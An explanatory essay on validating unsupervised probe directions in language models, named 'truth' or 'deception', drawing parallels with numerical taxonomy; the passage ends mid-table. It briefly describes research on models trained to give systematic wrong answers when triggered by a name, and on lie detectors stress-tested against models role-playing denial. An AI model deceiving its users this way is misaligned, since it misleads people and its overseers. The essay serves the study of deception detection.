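# How to check that a direction found without labels inside a language model tracks the concept it is named after

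## Directions found without labels, and what it means for one to track a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called the activation and usually has a thousand or more entries. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, informally describes the activation as a summary of the text so far, which is why researchers often record it at the last token, where the sentence is complete.

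A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the activation. Projecting the activation onto the direction means multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products, which gives the text a single score. A linear probe sorts texts into two classes by whether this score is above or below a threshold. Researchers normally fit the probe to texts that people have already labelled, for example as true or false. They fit an unsupervised probe using only the activations, without labels, and name the resulting direction afterwards, perhaps "truth", "deception" or "intent".

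A direction's name is a hypothesis about which property the direction tracks. The named property is the target concept. The direction may instead track a proxy, a different property that correlates with the target concept in the data. For example, a direction named "truth" might track whether a statement sounds likely, or whether it agrees with somebody quoted in the text.

### Why anyone would do without labels

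Labels come from people, who make mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from two ways training can go wrong. A model that learns to imitate human text reproduces human errors, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly can output errors the raters miss. A probe fitted to human labels has the same weakness because, as *How well do truth probes generalise?* argues, labels push it towards what humans would call correct and away from what the model believes. The problem gets worse as questions get harder, and *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) raises it for models whose behaviour people can no longer reliably supervise.

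Even when people can easily check a fact, such as that cats are mammals, they cannot look up whether a particular model knows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. Intent is even harder to establish. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets deceptive intent aside and aims only at "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and concedes that even belief is difficult to establish in general. An unsupervised probe does at least avoid assuming that the model's truth values agree with human labels, which Schouten and Bloem (2025) count as its advantage in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

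Methods that find directions without labels are most useful where labels are missing, so nobody can score their results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call this the threat of silent failure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### Contrast pairs

Most of the methods start from contrast pairs, two versions of one text that differ only in the answer given. A researcher turns the question "Are cats mammals?" into "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other false, and the researcher does not need to know which.

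The activations of the two halves will differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because only one text is true. To remove the first difference, which is irrelevant to truth, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. They also rescale the activations, though they found this inessential.

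A simple model shows why the subtraction helps and when it fails. Suppose the activation of a "Yes" text is a sum of three parts, g + y + t·v, where g depends on the question's topic, y is the effect of the word "Yes", and v is a truth direction, with t = +1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and t = −1 if it is not. The matching "No" text has activation g + n − t·v. Write m for the average of t over all the questions. Subtracting the two averages removes y and n, and the difference between the halves of a pair becomes

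2(t − m)·v.

The topic has cancelled too, so only truth is left. If half the correct answers are "yes", then m = 0 and the truth part is unchanged. If every correct answer is "yes", then t = m for every question and the subtraction removes truth along with the ending. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that the original experiments all used balanced sets. Balancing a set takes labels, so the method may not be truly unsupervised. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance on mathematics problems with proposed solutions. When all the training solutions were correct, the probes did much worse, as the algebra predicts. When all were incorrect, the probes did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. The algebra does not predict this, so real activations evidently contain more than the three parts in this sum.

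The same algebra works for many properties besides truth. It applies to any property that only one half of each pair has, as long as which half has it varies from question to question.

### From pairs to a direction

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for a probe whose scores on the two halves of a pair behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The probe projects the normalised activation onto a direction, adds a constant, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Call its output p⁺ on the "Yes" half and p⁻ on the "No" half. The search minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

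consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, and the confidence loss exists to rule that out.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
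| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that a probe that ignores its input gets the lowest loss by always outputting 0.4. The bottom two rows show that the confidence loss penalizes two high outputs but not two low ones. Farquhar and colleagues, and later Schouten and Bloem, used a symmetric version of this loss.

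The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checked whether the result exceeded 0.5.

The two terms in the CCS loss do not contribute equally. Schouten and Bloem removed each in turn, using Llama-2-7b. On a dataset of statements about cities, probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average accuracy of 98%, compared with 70% for those trained with only the consistency loss. They found that the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which makes CCS more similar to principal component analysis than its motivation suggests.

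That technique is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in a set of points. Here the points are the pair differences, "Yes" half minus "No" half, and the top principal component serves as the probe. Vicidomini gives a short proof that the method uses no labels. If the differences d₁, d₂, … are the rows of a matrix D, the direction depends only on DᵀD, which is the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the two halves of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which leaves the product unchanged because the minus signs cancel. The method therefore returns the same line through the space whichever half of each pair counts as true. Unlike yes/no pairs, Vicidomini's pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", take knowledge of the facts to write. Vicidomini therefore notes that the dataset needs labels even though estimating the direction does not.

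Farquhar and colleagues also tried k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters. It places two centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes. This too gives a direction, c₁ − c₂, because a point d lies nearer to centre c₁ than to centre c₂ exactly when (c₁ − c₂)·d is greater than the threshold (|c₁|² − |c₂|²)/2.

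Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without using pairs. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations, each from a few active features out of a large learned set. Its training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on how many features are active or how strongly they are active. Each feature's direction is the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training the SAE again from another random seed can produce a partly different set of features. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a name. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) cautions that machine-written explanations of this kind "can appear plausible without being faithful".

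### Naming the direction, and finding which end is true

A threshold on any of these scores divides the texts into two groups. A researcher who calls the direction "truth" is claiming that one group contains the true statements and the other the false ones. This is the same as naming a cluster, because the researcher chooses the name for groups that the search found.

Finding a direction without labels also leaves its sign undetermined. Reversing a direction changes the sign of every score but leaves the line through the space the same, and a consistent CCS probe has the same loss when "true" and "false" are swapped, so someone has to decide which end is which. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy on the test set. Canavan and colleagues chose the one with the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen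 negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and reversing the direction turns 0.9 into 0.1. Both procedures use one bit of label information, and neither can give a result worse than chance.

Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to tell, without labels, which end of the direction means "true". If two statements x and y land in different groups, one of them is false, so "x and y" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. But this assumes that the direction tracks truth. Suppose it instead tracks what some person in the text would say. Someone who affirms x and denies y will also deny "x and y", so the test would give an equally clear result, but it would identify the end that means "the person denies it".

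### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues claimed that searching a language model for the consistency properties of truth should find truth, because few other features are likely to share those properties. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that forced the two answers to come out equally often. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treated as the ceiling. These averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across prompt phrasings as the accuracy of asking directly.

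The top principal component of the differences scored 70.1%, about one point behind CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, with its loss adding little.

Burns and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on whether CCS finds something other than the model's outputs. In the first, they put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that telescopes work by eye beams. For the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The drop may have occurred more because the prefix was unusual than because it was misleading, since most of the other models barely reacted to it and the results were similar when its answers were correct. The experiment is therefore not clear evidence that UnifiedQA represented correct answers while outputting wrong ones. In the second experiment,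 they arranged the text so that DeBERTa's outputs should be uninformative. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the outputs.

The CCS paper acknowledges that its method can work only if a direction separating true from false exists, and that its experiments did not include a model that was actively lying. It also says that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy". Later results have been uneven. Schouten and Bloem got 100% on simple comparisons with Llama-2-7b and 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

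### A running example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no questions, half have the true answer "yes". Each text also mentions a named person's answer ("Maria thinks the answer is yes"), which is correct 90% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| True answer yes | 450 | 50 |
| True answer no | 50 | 450 |

Suppose direction A indicates the true answer without error, while direction B indicates the person's answer without error and contains no further information about truth. A search on contrast pairs could find either one. Maria's opinion appears in both halves of a pair, but the final "Yes" or "No" agrees with her in only one half, just as it is correct in only one half. Both properties are balanced across the 1,000 questions, and both survive the normalisation.

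Somebody who names B "truth" and scores it against the true answers will measure an accuracy of 90%, which is better than the average of the supervised probes in the 2022 experiments. The AUROC is also 0.90. B ranks a question whose true answer is "yes" above one whose true answer is "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, which adds 0.09. A and B give the same answer on 900 of the questions, so a test can distinguish them only by using the 100 that the person gets wrong.

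### Four different claims

When people say that a direction "represents truth" they may mean any of the following, and often they slide from one to the next.

1. The concept can be read off the activations by some probe.
2. The score on this direction follows this concept and not a proxy.
3. The model uses the direction in producing its output.
4. The direction is the model's own belief or intent, as opposed to its record of what is so or of what somebody else thinks.

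Given labels, the easiest thing to show is that a concept can be read off the activations. Vicidomini found that a supervised probe separated true from false in a small model with an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts. But this result describes the activations as a whole. In the running example, truth can be read off perfectly because A exists, but that doesn't help someone whose search has returned B.

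Whether the score follows the concept depends on the particular direction. Farquhar and colleagues built a case much like B by adding a line to each film review saying whether "Alice" thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Because her opinions were random, accuracy collapsed and the failure was obvious. If she had been right nine times in ten, accuracy would have looked excellent despite the same failure. A direction can also track a proxy that has nothing to do with a speaker in the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

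Whether the model uses a direction is a causal question, and a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be the right one for changing it. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction along which an activation must move for the model to treat the variable as having the opposite value. The two are the same if the concept is at right angles to everything else, but can differ if it is not. Suppose the activation has two entries and equals c·(1, 0) + z·(1, 1), where c is the concept and z is some other feature. Reading c without interference from z requires a direction that gives zero on (1, 1), such as (1, −1). Changing c without changing z requires adding a multiple of (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead raises c by 2 and lowers z by 1. Showing that the model uses a direction also doesn't show that the direction is named correctly. If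 the model tends to defer to Maria, changing the activations along B may well change its answers, even though B still reads Maria's opinion.

The claim about belief is the most ambitious, and it can fail even for A. A direction that reads the true answer without error cannot be the model's belief on questions where that belief is wrong or missing. Such questions are common. Vicidomini found that the model Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 64 of 200 factual prompts from a standard collection, though this method of counting gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Belief can also differ from output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that linear probes could usually still recover the model's knowledge.

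To test the claim, researchers have to define what counts as a belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five responses to each question. It then discards the questions where that answer is wrong, to keep only knowledge the model demonstrably has. This is reasonable for testing whether a probe still recovers the answer when the model plays a character who denies it. But on the remaining questions the default belief always matches the truth, so a direction that tracks the model's belief would score the same as one that tracks the truth.

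## What numerical taxonomy learned about groups found by computation

Biologists faced the same question after a few of them began to classify organisms by arithmetic in the late 1950s. In this method, called numerical taxonomy, they recorded many traits, computed how similar each organism was to every other, and used a fixed procedure to form groups. Taxonomy, the science of classifying living things, had relied on the judgement of people who had spent years studying one kind of organism. The founders of numerical taxonomy hoped to remove those people's biases from classification. They then had to work out whether the groups were real and what to call them.

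Peter Sneath, a founder of numerical taxonomy, came to the subject while studying *Chromobacterium*, a little-known genus of bacteria that occasionally infects people. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that he wanted to know how many species the genus contained, but found hardly any logic in how taxonomists drew up their groups and could not see how much weight to give each trait. He concluded that all traits should count equally, because a trait only looks important when many others correlate with it. If wings matter because a dozen other traits go along with them, those traits will already group the winged insects together, so wings need no extra weight.

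Robert Sokal's work on numerical taxonomy at the University of Kansas began with a bet, according to Sterner (2014) in *Well-Structured Biology*. Over lunch, Sokal wagered that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than his colleagues could in the traditional way. C. D. Michener, the department's authority on bees, gave him data on 122 traits of 98 species. The result slightly improved on Michener's classification, and Michener became a co-author. The two took a couple of years to realise that they had measured only how alike the bees were, not their ancestry. Agreement with an expert's classification had not exposed their mistake about what the computation tracked.

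### From traits to a tree

Sokal and Sneath set out the full procedure in a 1963 book, *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*. The taxonomist selects specimens, measures their traits and codes the traits as numbers. A computer then calculates the similarity of every pair and clusters the specimens into a branching tree. The taxonomist uses the tree to describe the groups and identify further specimens. Sterner explains that each step could use only the output of the step before. Earlier taxonomists had gone back and forth between traits and groups as they learned more, which also let them reweight the traits until the expected groups appeared.

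Under the rule against going back, a taxonomist still has to choose a measure of similarity. For example, a taxonomist could score four hypothetical insects on eight traits, with 1 for a trait the insect has and 0 for one it lacks.

| Insect | Trait 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
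| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, lists many measures that people had proposed for data like these. Two common ones are simple matching and the Jaccard index. For any pair of insects, let a be the number of traits both have, u the number that exactly one has, and d the number that neither has. Then

simple matching = (a + d)/(a + u + d)

Jaccard index = a/(a + u)

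Simple matching counts a shared absence as agreement, and the Jaccard index ignores it.

| Pair | Both have (a) | One has (u) | Neither has (d) | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| P, R | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| P, S | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Q, R | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Q, S | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| R, S | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

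A simple clustering rule joins the most similar pair into a group, averages its members' similarities to get the group's similarity to anything else, and repeats. Both measures join R and S first. Under simple matching, P and Q join next, with a similarity of 0.63, which gives the groups {P, Q} and {R, S}. Under the Jaccard index, P and Q have a similarity of zero, so Q joins R and S instead and P is left on its own.

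P and Q share no traits. Simple matching groups them because they lack the same five traits. The calculation can't show whether that is a good reason, because it depends on which traits they are. For example, it may be meaningful that two insects both lack wings, but not that they both lack feathers.

The two measures disagree here because some insects have many more traits than others. If every insect had exactly m of the p traits, two insects sharing a traits would differ on u = 2(m − a) traits. Simple matching would then equal 1 − 2(m − a)/p, and the Jaccard index would equal a/(2m − a). Both increase with a, so they would rank the pairs in the same order. Cormack reports a slightly more general version of this result.

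Measurements such as length raise a similar problem. Taxonomists often divided each measurement by its standard deviation (a measure of spread) across all the organisms, so that no measurement would dominate just because of its units. Cormack objects that the scaling should use the spread within each cluster, which is unknown until the clusters are found. Suppose two equally large groups have averages of +δ and −δ on some measurement, with a standard deviation of σ within each group. The standard deviation of the whole set is √(σ² + δ²), so after scaling the gap between the groups is 2δ/√(σ² + δ²), which never exceeds 2. With σ = 1, a gap of 20 shrinks to 1.99 and a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.41, so the scaling removes most of the better measurement's advantage. The optional rescaling step in Burns and colleagues' method also pools true and false texts.

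### Three requirements, and what they become for a direction

In 1964 Silvestri and Hill proposed that a biological classification should be objective, stable and predictive. Cormack's short definitions of all three carry over to directions with little change.

Objectivity means that independent workers should reach similar conclusions. For a direction, this would mean that two teams who choose their own questions, layer and search method find directions that rank the same texts in much the same order, and give those directions the same name. The names need a separate check, because the teams could agree on every score and still disagree about what the scores measure.

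Stability means that new data should change the classification very little, and Cormack extends this requirement to errors in the data. A researcher can test a direction's stability by refitting it on new questions, or on a set with some garbled texts, and comparing the old and new scores on a fixed list of statements.

A predictive classification lets biologists infer a new individual's traits from its group. Cormack connects this with stability. If the groups stay the same when biologists measure more traits, the groups must already have predicted those traits to some extent, which is possible only if the new traits correlate with the old ones. A direction's score should likewise predict something the search did not use, such as whether statements on an unfamiliar subject are true.

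Direction B from the running example, which tracks Maria's answer, would do well on all three requirements. Different teams working with texts of this kind could all find B, a new sample of 1,000 questions could return it, and it would predict the true answer to new questions 90% of the time. The requirements are good at catching a direction that is an accident of one sample or one researcher's habits. They are much less effective at catching a proxy, because a proxy that correlates reliably with the target concept will be stable and predictive for that reason. Testing predictivity on new texts helps only when the correlation doesn't hold in those texts.

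### Cormack's attack

Cormack presented his review to the Royal Statistical Society in March 1971, when he estimated that the field was producing more than 1,000 publications a year. He thought most of them were a waste. He wrote that ready-made classification programs had wasted more valuable scientific time than any other statistical innovation, except possibly multiple regression, and he condemned using numerical taxonomy as a "satisfactory alternative to clear thinking".

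Cormack's most useful point here is a distinction he takes from the statistician Maurice Kendall. Classifying a collection means finding groups that lie apart from each other, while dissecting it means cutting it into pieces, whether or not there are gaps in it. Cormack notes that any collection can be dissected, but not every collection can be classified. For example, two clusters of buildings with open country between them can be classified as two villages. If the villages have grown together, drawing a boundary between them is dissection.

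A threshold on a direction's scores always dissects the texts. Even a random direction has a high-scoring half, and somebody who reads that half looking for a theme may well find one. Cormack had this danger in mind when he argued that dissection, unlike classification, is no way to generate hypotheses, since some of them will come from the cut itself. A researcher can check whether the scores fall into two clumps, but neither result settles whether the direction's name is right. B would give two separate clumps and still have the wrong name. A direction that tracked the model's confidence in a statement, which presumably comes in degrees, might have no gap in its scores and still be correctly named.

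Williams and Lance, contemporaries of Cormack, answered this kind of criticism by saying that a classification is neither true nor false, only "profitable or unprofitable". That is a fair defence of a filing system, or of a direction that someone uses to sort texts without claiming to know what it tracks. Someone who names the direction "truth" cannot use this defence, because the name is a claim that can be false.

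Others blamed the clustering methods. Jardine, Jardine and Sibson required that a small change in the similarities produce only a small change in the tree. They rejected average-based clustering, the kind used on the four insects above, because it can fail this test. Cormack replied that their counterexamples showed the limits of classification itself, and was tempted to say that most data "are just not classifiable". On this view, when a direction keeps changing between runs, a better search may not help, because the activations may contain no single direction to find.

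In the discussion after the paper, the statistician M. Hills compared the field to reading tea leaves. Fortune-tellers, he said, also chose their raw material rather arbitrarily and argued passionately about technique, but people judged them only by whether they proved right, and only their successes were publicized. Directions could get the same selective publicity if researchers try many and report only those whose names seem to fit.

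### Similarity and descent

The longest dispute within biology was about what the groups should represent. Pheneticists, including Sokal and Sneath, grouped organisms by overall similarity. Cladists grouped them by descent, so that a group would consist of an ancestor and its descendants. The two methods usually agree because relatives tend to look alike, but they sometimes differ. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than a bird, but crocodiles share a more recent common ancestor with birds than with lizards. Similarity also misleads about descent when two lineages acquire the same trait independently, or when one lineage loses a trait and comes to resemble its distant ancestors.

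Similarity is a proxy for descent, in the sense this report uses for directions. It is a real property, and people may have good reasons to classify by it. But Sokal and Michener mistook similarity for descent in their bees, and using more traits or a better clustering method would not have corrected that mistake.

Pheneticists accused their opponents of arguing in a circle by using beliefs about evolution to interpret traits and then using those traits to infer evolution. The entomologist Willi Hennig, whose 1950 book shaped cladistics, defended a back-and-forth of this kind. According to Sterner, Hennig thought the reasoning was circular in logic but not in practice, because a researcher could check the proposed relationships against other evidence, such as where the species live, then correct them and check again. Researchers do something similar when they name a direction after reading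 its highest-scoring texts and then gather more texts to test the name. This is reasonable as long as the new texts could count against the name, but it becomes circular if the researcher picks only texts that fit.

Since nobody knew the true family tree of real organisms, the two sides looked for other ways to compare their methods. One was taxonomic congruence, the degree to which two classifications of the same organisms contain the same groups. A biologist might classify insects by the traits of the larvae and again by the traits of the adults. If the method reflects something real about the insects, the two classifications should be similar. *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base* (Sokal, 1983) notes that Mickevich, Farris and others had claimed that classifications by descent were empirically better on various such criteria. Rohlf, Colless and Sokal had replied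 that both the evidence and the methods were flawed.

Congruence scores are easy to misread because the same score could come from two methods that disagree in general or only about one organism. One index divides the number of groups that two trees share by n − 2, the number of groups in a fully branching tree of n organisms (not counting single organisms and the whole set). For the four insects, simple matching gives a tree with the groups {P, Q} and {R, S}, and the Jaccard index gives {R, S} and {Q, R, S}. The trees share one of two possible groups, so the index is 0.5. If P is removed, the trees become identical and the index rises to 1.

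Two directions can also agree closely while tracking different things. In the running example, the outputs of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, although only A tracks the truth. A correlation that high would look like good evidence that two searches had found the same thing. Using different data for each search does not help if both sets of texts quote somebody who is usually right.

Cormack thought that dividing the traits into subsets and clustering on each was one of the two most informative kinds of study, and he was surprised by how few people had done it. Many of the studies he knew of found close agreement between methods, and some found it even between different subsets of traits, but others found that the outcome depended heavily on the choice of similarity index and threshold.

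### Animals with a known family tree

Cormack also recommended trying the methods on invented data with a known structure. The best-known case in taxonomy is the Caminalcules, a set of imaginary animals that the biologist Joseph Camin drew at the University of Kansas. He traced each animal from the previous one and changed only the features he wanted to change, so every drawing had a definite ancestor. The set has 29 living species and 48 fossil ones, which evolved over 19 time periods. Camin revealed the true tree to Sokal in 1970. Sokal restricted access to it even among people working on the project, and says he became closely familiar with it only in 1981.

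Sokal's team coded the living species on 85 traits and clustered them by similarity. They obtained five main groups, which Sokal calls genera. Each corresponds to a branch of the true tree, which is a real success for a method that used no information about descent. However, the five branches started at very different times, and no one could have learned from the similarities that genera of the same rank differed in age.

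Sokal also used the Caminalcules to measure how stable the groups were when the data were revised. When he re-examined the drawings, he found 13 apparent errors among 2,494 entries in the old data, and he changed the coding or measurement of 33 traits. With correlation as the measure of similarity, the old and new trees shared 24 of 27 possible groups, a congruence of 0.889. With a measure of distance, they shared 22 of 27, a congruence of 0.815. All the changes in grouping were among closely related species, and the genera stayed the same.

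Changing the measure had a larger effect. Distance and correlation gave substantially different groupings, including different genera. Sokal adopted the correlation tree as the standard, partly because earlier work had shown that it came closer to the groups taxonomists made by eye. He explains that correlation responds more to shape than distance does, and that taxonomists judge mainly by shape. This is a sensible reason, but it means that human judgement helped select the result of a procedure meant to avoid it. The correlation tree also reproduced the similarities in the data very closely, but that is not evidence that the similarities follow descent.

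If the evolutionary tree is known, biologists can calculate how far similarity could mislead them about descent. Sokal divides the total trait change on the true tree by the least change that could have produced the same range of traits. A trait that is either present or absent needs at least one change. If it arises separately in two lineages, it adds two changes to the total, which raises the ratio. For real organisms the actual total is unknown, so biologists can only estimate how much of the resemblance is independent of descent. Similarly, people who look for a truth direction without labels can only estimate how much of what they find reflects proxies for truth.

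The value of the Caminalcules as a test depends on how closely they resemble real animals. Camin never made his rules explicit, and he produced only one family tree. Sokal compared them with 19 published data sets, mostly on real organisms, and found their measurable properties within the usual range, which is about as much as anyone could do to check the resemblance. Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar test when they planted Alice's opinion in film reviews, and it raises the same doubt, because a planted opinion may be easier to find than naturally occurring proxies.

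A more common test used real organisms that already had an accepted classification. Cormack describes one study, "not the worst", in which a method at first placed 12% of the organisms correctly. The researchers modified it and reached 60%, then added features that imitated how experts had formed the groups and reached nearly 80%. Cormack concluded that the method would be useless for an atypical organism that the experts found hard to place. The warning applies to any unsupervised probe that people have adjusted until it does well on labelled questions, because it is meant for questions where nobody has reliable labels.

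### Which clusters count as true

The statistician Christian Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2018) that there is no correct grouping until somebody says what the grouping is for, whereas these disputes assume that there is one to find. He lists thirteen properties that people may want clusters to have, and some of them conflict. For instance, people may want the members of a cluster to be similar to one another, and may also want the cluster to be a connected region where points are dense. But a long, thin region can be dense throughout and still have very different members at its two ends.

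In a standard illustration, k-means fails to separate a ball of points from a ring around it. Hennig points out that the largest distances in the picture are between points on opposite sides of the ring. The ring is one cluster if clusters are meant to be separated by gaps, but it is a poor cluster if members are meant to be close together. Each method in effect defines what counts as a true cluster, and k-means is the right method when the aim is to represent every point by a nearby centre.

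Hennig separates realist aims from constructive ones. A researcher with a constructive aim wants to divide the data for a practical purpose, as a company does when it divides its customers into market segments, and it doesn't matter whether the divisions exist independently. A realist aim is to discover groups that are really there. Hennig considers this aim legitimate but thinks researchers can't achieve it from the data alone. For example, biologists often define a species by interbreeding, but they usually have genetic data rather than data on which organisms interbreed. They need to know how interbreeding affects genes before they can say what kind of cluster would be a species.

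Calling a direction "truth" or "deception" is also a realist claim, so the researcher has to say what a truth direction, for example, would look like in the activations, and why. One answer is that it would have the consistency CCS searches for, but a direction that tracks Maria's opinion would have the same consistency.

Hennig also argues that a real division need not show up as a cluster. Men and women are real categories, but they may not differ at all in their answers to an attitude survey. Similarly, a model could represent truth while the most prominent division in its activations was something else, such as the topic or style of the text. Hennig adds that a method that fails to recover the known classes in a test dataset may have found another division that is just as real, and that recovering them shows only that the method is useful for problems where the unknown groups are of a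 similar kind.

### Whether leaving out labels removes bias

Sneath describes the product of numerical taxonomy as "objective groupings". The description is partly justified, because a procedure that never uses an expert's classification cannot copy the expert's mistakes. Likewise, an unsupervised probe cannot copy errors in human labels.

But somebody still has to choose the traits. If each trait counts equally, a biologist who records wing length, wing area and the number of wing veins gives wings three times the weight of a feature recorded once. Cormack argues that debates about weighting become pointless once people realise that any recorded trait has infinitely more weight than an unrecorded one. He adds that easily observed traits may have little to do with the real structure, and gives the periodic table as an example.

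Equal weighting is often not well defined. Petals can be white, red or striped, but a flower without petals has no petal colour. Taxonomists proposed several incompatible rules for whether having petals should count as one trait or count for more because the colour depends on it. The problem was common, since 79 of the 106 traits that Sokal used for the Caminalcules did not apply to every animal.

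Hennig makes the same argument with social classes. Researchers can define them by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or who associates with whom, and the choice of variables largely determines which classes a clustering method will find. People who search for directions make similar choices when they write the questions, decide whether the texts quote anybody, pick a layer and normalise the activations. They then name the direction they find, and the name can reflect the same preconceptions that labels would have.

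The numerical taxonomists could more safely claim that their choices were open to inspection. Sterner describes the founders as outsiders who wanted classifications that did not depend on an expert's private skill. Anyone could take the table of traits, change the similarity measure and see how the groups changed. Hennig similarly argues that clustering becomes scientific "not through uniqueness but through transparent and open communication". This openness is an advantage over unexplained judgement because it makes bias easier to find, but it does not reduce the bias.

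### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The taxonomists had an easier task in two ways. Each of their traits had a meaning, so they could see that a group consisted of the insects without wings, whereas a single entry in an activation usually has no obvious meaning. They also agreed that their organisms had a history of descent, even when they disagreed about whether to classify by it. It is much less clear that a language model has beliefs or intentions for a direction to match.

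Researchers can change a language model or its input and observe the result, whereas taxonomists could not repeat the evolution of bees with one trait altered. A researcher can add a multiple of a direction to the activations and watch the output, or train a new model with a known peculiarity, as Mallen and colleagues did. Editing the texts is simpler. If a researcher reverses Maria's stated answer in all 1,000 texts, leaves the questions alone and records the activations again, direction A will still match the true answer every time, but direction B's agreement with it will fall from 90% to 10%.

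## Why a good fit to the search objective does not identify the concept

A model represents many things besides truth, so someone searching for a truth direction without labels needs a reason to expect the search to find it. Burns and colleagues thought that truth obeys two logical constraints and that few other features in a language model would obey both. The consistency loss in CCS expresses one constraint, and they interpret the confidence loss as expressing the other, the law of excluded middle, which requires either a statement or its negation to be true.

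Truth obeys the constraints, but the argument works only if few other features do. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not exclude any yes/no feature of the questions.

### Two theorems

Take any yes/no feature, and write h = 1 for a question that has it and h = 0 for a question that lacks it. The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now let a probe output p⁺ = h on the "Yes" half of each pair and p⁻ = 1 − h on the "No" half. Its losses are

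consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The total loss is therefore the lowest possible. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. So for any feature, some probe has a perfect CCS loss and sorts the questions by that feature. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways to answer 1,000 yes/no questions, and each has such a probe.

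In the running example, probes that output exactly 0 or 1 along directions A (the true answer) and B (Maria's answer) would have these outputs:

| True answer | Maria's answer | Questions | A: p⁺, p⁻ | B: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 450 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 50 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
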